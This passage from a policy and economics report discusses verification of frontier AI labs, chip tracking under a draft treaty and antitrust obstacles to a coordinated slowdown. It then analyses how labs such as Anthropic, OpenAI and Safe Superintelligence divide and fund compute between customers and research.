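Only someone with access to a model can measure its perplexity. The leading proposal for giving outsiders that access is to place embedded evaluators in labs. They would have employee-like access and check the lab's safety practices and commitments. Amodei calls this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

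Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and had begun working with them by November. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has said it will allow at least some form of them. Labs also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This is weaker than requiring access, and he now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators by law.

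Karpf replies that supervisors can do their job in banks because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who depends on the lab's goodwill has no such power. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to eventually apply for them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

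METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives this criticism some support. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic did not let METR examine how the company divided its research compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic also barred METR from publishing the company's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Anyone checking a speed limit would need both pieces of information. Still, METR published a finding that alarmed many researchers, which it could not have done without Anthropic's cooperation.

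Governments have done less to check on each other. In September 2026 the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either country check what the other was training.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead an executive council. The treaty relies on tracking chips, because a government can count them without the developer's cooperation. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Because so few companies make advanced chips, officials could track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would visit data centers to check whether the chips were running existing models for customers or training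 new ones. Tamper-resistant hardware could take over some of this checking once engineers develop it.

A frontier lab would be very hard to hide. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s a year ago, more than 100,000 times what the treaty would allow outside monitored sites. Small violations would be easier to hide. About 130 H100s, each running at 10^15 operations a second, could complete a 10^24 run in three months. They would have cost around $4 million in 2025, and a smuggler could fit them in a truck. A run a thousand times larger would need 130,000 chips to finish in the same time, and a matching power supply. Inspectors would therefore be most likely to catch the largest and probably most dangerous projects, but small ones would matter more as algorithms improved.

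Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on exports of these same chips. The controls help American labs stay ahead, but they also give China a reason to see any limit as a way to keep it behind, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The draft treaty would impose the same training limits on both countries, which, according to the draft itself, would give up America's lead.

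### Whether rivals may legally agree

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer customers. A joint promise not to train better models could break that law even if the labs made it for safety reasons. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let labs discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

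On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements seem weak evidence of an agreement, because rivals can reach the same opinion independently. Pachocki's plan would carry more legal risk, because labs would promise one another not to build models beyond a stated level.

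The waiver has opponents too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss limits on training could also discuss prices. If Congress set the limits, the labs would need much less antitrust protection, since each would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

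### Countries and companies that do not join

According to a 2025 estimate in the draft treaty, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Whether the leading labs slow down or stop, they can delay the frontier only by the length of their lead before someone overtakes them. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up after 12 months, during which the Americans have made six months' worth of progress. The frontier is then six months behind where it would have been, the same delay that a complete six-month pause would cause.

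The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require either a longer American lead or China's participation, which may be why he wants both export controls and talks. Followers would probably lose some speed if the leaders slowed down, since they learn from the leaders' models, but the calculation assumes they wouldn't.

People also disagree about how much an American lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, the blogger Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, for its lead to be dangerous. If a short Chinese lead would do little harm, the winner's advantage is small and American labs could safely slow down for longer.

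Under the draft treaty, members would use sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports to pressure countries that refused to join, and would disrupt their projects if necessary. The United States and China together could probably make this work against most countries for as long as a dangerous project needed huge numbers of chips. Neither could stop the other this way without risking a war.

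### How many of the conditions hold

The American labs are closer to pacing themselves than the world is to a halt. The ratings below are judgments as of December 2026.

| Condition | Pacing by American labs | Worldwide halt short of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Partly met: most lab leaders say yes, the White House resists | Unmet |
| Measurable limit | Partly met: two candidates, no agreed number | Partly met: compute thresholds exist on paper |
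| Verification | Partly met: at two labs, on the labs' terms | Unmet |
| Control of supply | Met: the data centers are large and known | Partly met: few chipmakers, but smuggling and untracked chips |
| Legality | Unmet without a law or a waiver | Unmet, though a ratified treaty would settle most of it |
| Cover against outsiders | Partly met: for about as long as the American lead lasts | Unmet |

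The six conditions are not independent, because a US government that wanted a slowdown could choose a limit, send in evaluators and make the arrangement legal. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would therefore be too pessimistic. With a 70% chance for each condition, it would put the chance of meeting all six at only 12%. Most of the gaps in the left-hand column come from a lack of will, and that can change quickly. It took less than a year to go from a petition by outsiders to lab leaders asking for limits on themselves. Supply and outsiders, however, get harder to control as training gets cheaper.

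This evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim that no realistic agreement could prevent AGI. Congress and the president could remove every obstacle to an agreement on the American side, and the United States and China could still enforce one together through the chip supply. But no lab has yet accepted a binding limit on capability, and the two governments have agreed on little more than a hotline. Pacing would not refute the claim even if it worked perfectly, because Amodei still wants to build powerful AI, only more slowly. His plan could change when AGI arrives and how safe it is, but only a halt like the one in the draft treaty would prevent it.

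## Measuring how a lab splits computing power between customers and research

No lab has accepted a binding limit on capability, so each still decides how much compute to devote to making its models more capable. Labs seldom publish how they divide compute between customers and research, but outsiders can often estimate the split from a lab's accounts, press reports and the size of its released models.

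### From the whole bill to the final training run

Anthropic's spending in 2025 is a good example of the method. Epoch AI reconstructed it from press reports in four steps:

1. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, so it spent about $9.7 billion.
2. Its gross margin was 40%. The other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, paid for inference.
3. It spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI counts as research compute.
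4. The remaining $2.9 billion went on salaries and everything else.

Anthropic therefore spent $6.8 billion on compute, 60% of it on research. Research compute was 42% of its total spending, so the percentage quoted for research depends on whether the total is compute spending or all spending.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the news site The Information put Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 at $6.8 billion. The Information also published the underlying figures, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the figures came from different outlets. Step 2 is the weakest step because it assumes that inference is the only direct cost of serving customers. If the margin was calculated after also deducting commissions to cloud companies, Anthropic spent less than $2.7 billion on inference.

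The next step is to split research compute into final training runs, which produce the models that customers will use, and everything that leads up to them, including models that the lab never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they took:

cost = FLOP / (chip's top speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

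Utilization is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose a run takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-R1 did, on chips that can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, it needs about 4.5 million chip-hours and costs $9 million. Denain and Wu let utilization vary from roughly 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $5 million to $22 million.

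Researchers compared each company's research spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a lab pays for research months before a launch. Final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of it comes from one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

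The training cost of a named model is a poor guide to what its developer spends on research. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and $4.5 billion on other research. A cap on only the largest training runs would not directly limit most of that spending.

Denain and Wu also wondered whether companies behind the frontier could skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to answer the question.

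### The split up to 2025

The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Lab and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference | Research share of compute | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | n/a | 5 | 2 | about 70% | Epoch AI's estimates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% | Revenue audited but leaked, compute total reported, split estimated |
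| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% | Press reports, inference derived from the margin |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 0.053 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% | Company's share-sale documents |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 0.027 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% | Company's share-sale documents |

capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI never filed it with regulators. The compute total of $16.3 billion comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected. For Anthropic, auditors later put 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so the press figure was about 2% too low.

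The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell by about 20 percentage points in a year, but the company spent around $3 billion more on research compute because its total compute bill more than doubled. The drop in share doesn't by itself show that the company was losing interest in research.

A high research share of compute can mislead too. Z.ai spent 20 times as much on research compute as on inference, mostly because it had few sales. A new lab with no customers would devote 100% of its compute to research, whether or not it was willing to give up revenue for long-term capability.

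### The figures for 2026

Much better figures for Anthropic became available in October 2026, when it filed a Form S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. Auditors have checked the annual accounts for 2025 but none of the 2026 figures (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*).

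The amounts are again in billions of dollars, and the subtractions use unrounded figures.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Revenue left after compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 7.1 | −0.6 |

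*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the second-quarter compute cost. Subtracting it from the half-year total of $8.945 billion in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first-quarter cost. Applying the 77% increase that Strauss and O'Reilly report gives the third-quarter cost, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion.

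Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of compute its "compute efficiency". In the last quarter of 2025 it was about 0.7, so revenue did not cover the cost of the compute the company used. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was twice that cost. The ratio fell in the third quarter because compute costs grew faster than revenue.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* traces Anthropic's spending back to $433 million in 2023. Press reports put it at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and spending in the latest quarter was at an annual rate of almost $40 billion. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year over a comparable period.

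Outsiders still depend on reports for OpenAI's finances. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which implies adjusted costs of almost $21 billion. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. A quarter of that is $12.5 billion, which would give OpenAI about $0.80 of revenue per dollar of compute, less than half of Anthropic's ratio. The comparison is rough because the $50 billion was a plan and OpenAI would not have spent it evenly over the year.

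None of these 2026 totals separates research from inference. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make labs report how many tokens they process for customers and what each token costs them. Multiplying the two would give the cost of inference, and the rest of the compute spending would be research. Oil producers already have to publish their output and average cost per barrel.

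Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs disclose three things, including how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own measurements. Embedded evaluators would monitor the numbers. Their monitoring would help most if they could also see how much research compute went to safety, which Anthropic did not let METR examine.

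### Where the accounts can mislead

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Suppose a customer pays $100, the compute costs $40 and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and deducts the $40 and the $30 as expenses, leaving $30 in profit. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and did not pay for the compute, so the same sale would have given it $20 in revenue and $20 in profit. Anthropic's revenue would therefore look five times as large as OpenAI's, though its profit would be only one and a half times as large.

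The difference hardly mattered in 2025, when Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million, or 8% of revenue. In 2026, more than 40% of its revenue came from sales through them. Epoch AI estimated that the cloud companies kept 20% to 40% of such sales under the earlier terms. If they still do, they took roughly $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic does not disclose the amount.

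These sales also make a lab's compute harder to measure. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on its partners' services, but may not be free to use them for research. Including or excluding such chips changes Epoch AI's estimates of a lab's total compute by about 10% to 25%.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported their profitability both with and without the cost of training, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's 2025 result depends heavily on which costs are included. It had $1.8 billion left after paying for inference, but lost $1.1 billion after salaries and other expenses, and $5.2 billion once research compute was also included.

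SiliconANGLE's argument that training is now part of the cost of the product, not a research expense, is too simple, because a lab doesn't have to train another model to serve one more customer. A manager setting prices can therefore reasonably leave training out. But a lab that stopped training would soon have an outdated product, so an investor asking whether the business can support itself must include it.

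**Paper losses.** Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. Convertible notes and similar contracts accounted for $94.3 billion of the loss. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 and the promised shares become worth $300, accounting rules require the company to record a loss of $200. The loss comes from the rise in the value of the company's shares, and no cash leaves the company.

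Anthropic's operating loss over the same nine months was only $1.3 billion, and it earned $2.4 billion in interest. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the paper loss, arguing that the notes had in effect already become shares. That change leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but the loss doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay for its chips. The same caution applies to OpenAI, whose net loss of $60.4 billion in 2025 was almost three times its operating loss of $20.9 billion.

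**Adjusted profit.** Some operating expenses involve no cash. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Nolan reports that without that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. Pay in shares is still a cost to the other shareholders, and employees might want cash if the share price fell.

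Early reports of adjusted profit can also be wrong. Mowshowitz cited Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue and an 11% adjusted margin. A week later, the company reported $17.0 billion and 15%.

A lab's spending on compute can grow faster than its computing power if it pays higher prices. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute deals in the third quarter, and these cost much more than its multi-year contracts for the same computing power. If the short-term price were double the multi-year price and Anthropic had bought no short-term compute the quarter before, its computing power would have grown by only about 31%, while its spending grew by 77%.

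Comparisons between labs have the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, but OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 74% as much data center power at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and may have rented cheaper chips. The power comparison also relies on OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity.

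Anthropic's new leases will make its reported compute expense harder to compare with earlier figures. The company used to buy most of its compute as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, and accountants spread the cost of leased equipment over time, as they do with an investment. Reported compute expense could therefore change even if the number of chips in use stays the same.

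### What customers' money can pay for

A simple rule connects gross margin to research. Let R be a lab's revenue and m its gross margin, and assume that inference is the only direct cost of serving customers. Inference then costs (1 − m)R, and gross profit is mR. If the lab spends all its gross profit on research compute and raises no other money, research's share of compute is

mR / [(1 − m)R + mR] = m.

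A lab with a 40% gross margin can devote 40% of its compute to research without help from investors. In 2025 Anthropic's gross profit was 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $1.8 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on research compute, so investors covered at least $2.3 billion. Research therefore took 60% of its compute instead of 40%.

The rule leaves out salaries. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on salaries and other expenses, more than its whole gross profit. If customers' money paid for those expenses first, investors covered the remaining $1.1 billion of those expenses and all $4.1 billion of research compute. The figure of $2.3 billion depends on assigning gross profit to compute first.

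Including these expenses makes the rule more realistic. If they equal a fraction s of revenue, the research share that a lab can afford falls from m to (m − s)/(1 − s). A lab with a gross margin of 70% that spends 30% of revenue on salaries and other expenses can afford a research share of 57%. The rule also omits interest, taxes and, unless the gross margin already deducts them, commissions to cloud partners.

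Most labs won't spend exactly what they earn, so it helps to have a formula for the share they actually choose. If E is revenue per dollar of compute,

research share = 1 − (1 − m) × E.

When E is 1, the lab spends as much on compute as it earns, and the formula gives m, as before. For Anthropic in 2025, E was 4.5/6.8, or 0.66, and the formula gives a share of 60%.

In the third quarter of 2026, E was about 1.7. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill, including research, by $7.1 billion. Even if cloud partners took $2.7 billion of that, customers still paid for all the research compute, which they had not done in 2025. This conclusion doesn't depend on how Anthropic divided its compute between customers and research.

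The exact division does depend on the margin, which outsiders disagree about. Here m deducts only the cost of inference:

| Assumed gross margin, third quarter of 2026 | Inference, in billions | Research compute, in billions | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.5 | $1.3 | 14% |
| 60% | $6.8 | $3.0 | 31% |
| 70% | $5.1 | $4.7 | 48% |
| 85% | $2.5 | $7.3 | 74% |

PitchBook's estimate of a 44% gross margin for the second quarter was probably too low. It implies that the direct cost of serving customers was 56% of $11.6 billion in revenue, or $6.5 billion, but the filing shows that Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on compute for all purposes. Commissions to cloud partners could account for the difference, but they would have to be large to leave much compute for research.

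Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher margin. A lab can report a higher margin by leaving out commissions or the cost of free users, so it is safer to treat the bottom row as an upper limit than as a best guess. Even without the extremes, margins of 60% and 70% give research shares of 31% and 48%. Any precise research share for Anthropic calculated from its revenue and compute bill alone therefore depends on an assumed margin.

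### When the next chip should go to research

The gross-margin rule shows what a lab can afford, but not what it should choose. To find the best split, economists compare the effects of a small change. A lab should move compute from customers to research until the future gain from the next chip moved, discounted for delay and risk, equals the profit the lab loses today. This works because labs usually run the most promising experiments first and drop the least valuable customers first, so each additional chip moved adds less future gain and loses more profit.

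When a lab moves computing power from customers to research, it can lose much more in immediate profit than the compute cost. If it has already paid for a chip, it saves nothing by taking it away from customers. At a gross margin of 40%, each dollar spent on inference brings in $1.67 of revenue on average. At 70%, it brings in $3.33. Higher margins therefore make research easier to afford but also increase the revenue lost by moving compute to it. These averages overstate the loss from a small move, since a lab could start by turning away free users or those who pay least.

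To estimate the future gain, suppose the research would raise next year's profit by a if the market stayed the same size. The market grows by a factor G each year, and a fraction k of the advantage survives from one year to the next. With a discount rate of r, the gain over three years is

a × (x + kx² + k²x³), where x = G / (1 + r).

The table shows how large a must be to justify giving up one dollar of profit today, if r is 25%.

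| Advantage that survives each year (k) | Market stays the same size | Market doubles every year | Market triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.61 | $0.16 | $0.06 |
| 50% | $0.80 | $0.26 | $0.11 |
| 10% | $1.15 | $0.53 | $0.32 |

In a market that isn't growing, research has to pay off almost twice as well if rivals catch up so fast that only 10% of the advantage survives each year as it does if 80% survives. Market growth matters more than how fast rivals catch up. When half the advantage survives each year, a market that doubles annually reduces the required payoff from 80 cents to 26 cents.

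Recent growth has been even faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But tripling every year for another three years would bring it to about $2.8 trillion, and Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%, so the right-hand column is a poor basis for a plan.

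When models age quickly, a lab can still have reason to put computing power into research instead of serving customers. Fast aging shortens the benefit of a new model, but it also shortens the life of the old one. A lab that neglects research while its rivals improve may lose the customers it has, so an estimate of research's value should include the profit it protects as well as the profit it adds. Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence of this pressure. Between the second and third quarters, discounts and price cuts that came with new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or 5% of the second quarter's total.

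Growing demand can also be a reason to give computing power to customers. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Turning one of them away could cost the lab years of growing sales as well as this quarter's profit. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term compute suggests that it thought an extra chip was worth more than the usual price. A lab that can rent more chips does not have to take them from customers, but it should still compare the gain from each use with the rental price.

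The hardest number to estimate is a, especially if a lab expects its research to lead to AGI. Suppose its leaders think building AGI first would be worth $10 trillion in today's money. Giving up $10 billion of profit would make sense if it raised their chance of being first by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, so leaders who believe in a large enough prize can justify almost any amount of research. A director can ask how the split would change if AGI were worth nothing to the lab and research had to pay for itself through better products.

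The rule also counts only gains and losses to the lab. If the lab's research raised the risk of a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who own none of its shares, so the split that maximizes its profit could put too much compute into capabilities and too little into safety.

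## Comparing how labs choose and pay for long-term research

Lab executives decide how to divide their compute by arguing about it, sometimes in a hurry, rather than by using a formula. Their decisions depend heavily on who is paying. The money for long-term research can come from customers, a rich parent company, rivals who rent the lab's spare chips, or investors willing to wait years for a product.

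| Lab | Who supplies the money | Who divides the compute | What the lab gives up | What could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumers, businesses, investors | Top executives | Research that doesn't help ChatGPT or coding | A rival with a better product |
| Anthropic | Mainly businesses, plus investors | Not public | Most of the consumer market | Programmers switching to another model |
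| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, including a chip supplier | Its founders | Revenue and users | Investors losing patience |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, mostly from advertising | Alphabet's management | Chips that Google's other businesses want | A threat to search |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, from advertising | Meta's management | Better feeds and advertisements | Shareholders, or a weak advertising market |
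| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, customers, rivals who rent chips | Elon Musk | Chips for Grok | Tenants leaving |
| DeepSeek, in its early years | Its founder's hedge fund | Its founder | Sales | A shortage of chips |
| MiniMax and Z.ai | Shareholders, some customers | Management | Control over how long they can lose money | A falling share price |

### OpenAI: products pay for research

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investment, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on compute, far more than donors would give. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In June 2020 OpenAI started selling access to its GPT-3 model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

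Selling API access also gave OpenAI training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected requests that people had typed into the API. Contractors wrote good answers to some requests and ranked the model's answers to others, and OpenAI trained the model to give the kind of answer they preferred. After this training, contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

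A very popular product can also take compute away from research. In late March 2025, people rushed to try ChatGPT's new image generator (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour (Digital Watch, *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*). OpenAI limited use of the generator, delayed other features and borrowed compute from its researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later called these "very painful decisions" and described them as "sacrificing the future for the present" (Gizmodo).

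The decision may still have been right, since some of those users might otherwise have tried a rival and stayed there. Outsiders don't know how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long, so they can't estimate how much research it lost.

In a podcast interview in October 2025, Brockman said that Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products at the time, helped set the split between research and products. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the head of research, then divided the research compute among projects. This may have changed, because Brockman now oversees both the product teams and data center construction, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*.

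Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that those who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora felt neglected.

In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model to wide praise, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The memo postponed several other projects, including advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT early the next year. The code red therefore delayed advertising revenue to keep the users that revenue would depend on, so it was not a choice between revenue and research.

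In March 2026 OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. Its statement, reproduced by Business News Orange County (2026), mentioned growing demand for compute. In *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise*, the research firm Sacra estimates that a 10-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time, or about $1.33 at $2 per chip-hour. Sacra attributes the decision partly to Anthropic's success in selling AI to programmers.

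In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman defends closing Sora on research grounds. He says that OpenAI has settled the debate about how far text models can go, and that they will lead to AGI. He adds that the pain of allocating compute inside OpenAI "goes up, not down, over time". If he is right about text models, closing Sora helped long-term research as well as revenue, but if AGI requires something they lack, OpenAI may have denied compute to the projects that would have found it.

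Safety research also had trouble getting compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received it. Other groups wanted the same chips, and the public promise evidently did little to protect the team's share. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account of the shortage.

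### Anthropic: selling to businesses and programmers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because they worried about setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already the chatbot most consumers knew.

Anthropic did better with businesses. Sacra's *OpenAI Redirects GPUs Toward Codex* estimates that by March 2025 about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, much of it from companies that make coding tools, such as Cursor. Anthropic then began selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, directly to programmers.

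Selling coding models fits unusually well with AI research. Researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing code, so a model that customers will pay for can also speed up the lab's own work. Using chips to train a better image generator doesn't help researchers in the same way.

A risk of selling through other companies' products is that those companies can change suppliers or owners. SpaceX, a competitor of Anthropic, has since bought Cursor, one of the companies that helped Anthropic grow.

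Anthropic has also been short of chips. In April 2026 Axios reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own usage limits. Anthropic was scheduling training around peak hours, according to a person familiar with the matter.

Scheduling can ease the trade-off between serving customers and doing research. Suppose a lab needs 100 chips to serve customers for the busiest 12 hours of the day and only 50 for the other 12. Using the 50 spare chips for research in the quieter hours provides 600 chip-hours a day, a quarter of the lab's total, without turning customers away. There is less spare capacity if customers are spread across time zones or leave AI agents running overnight.

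### Safe Superintelligence: research before products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It said that having nothing to sell until then would leave it "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Investors have paid for everything at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which employs about 50 people. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists investments of $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The last figure is less certain because Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the amount.

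Sutskever defended the plan in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion. Other labs raise far more, but he said they spend much of it on inference, engineers, salespeople and research into product features, and divide the rest among many projects. He argued that the gap in research compute between SSI and its rivals was therefore smaller than the fundraising totals suggest.

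Patel replied that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. If SSI had spent its whole $3 billion on compute over three years, it would have had $1 billion a year. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, so SSI could match its spending on one project only if OpenAI divided its budget evenly among eight. Such a split isn't absurd, but OpenAI can move chips to its best project at any time.

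Sutskever also thinks testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computer. In 2012 researchers used two chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current interest in neural networks. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used no more than 64 chips. Patel objected that people recognized the transformer's importance only after it kept working at larger scales. A lab with 50 promising ideas and little compute might not be able to tell which is the next transformer.

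By the time of the interview, Sutskever was less committed to going straight to superintelligence. Asked whether that was still the plan, he said "Maybe". Staying out of the market would spare SSI the "rat race" and the compromises that come with it. But he could imagine changing course if superintelligence turned out to be far off. He had also come to think it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work, which he said is nothing like reading an essay about a future system.

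He added that even a lab going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. He compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to learn any job, rather than a mind that already knows every job. Because such a system would learn partly by working, SSI would then need customers and inference chips, which it has so far done without. Its plan may therefore only postpone the trade-off between revenue and long-term capability.

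In July 2026 SSI announced that its research was "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It expected Nvidia's investment to increase its compute tenfold within a year. Nvidia (2026) said it invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. That is some evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, SSI had mostly used Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's. If SSI spends the money on Nvidia's chips, much of it will return to Nvidia as sales, so Nvidia could invest with less confidence in the research than an investor with nothing to sell would need.

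SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by November 26, 2026, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). An investor had suggested that a model would come out in August, but none did. FutureSearch now puts the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 3%, down from 38% in August. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before 2029. These are one forecaster's estimates about a very secretive company.

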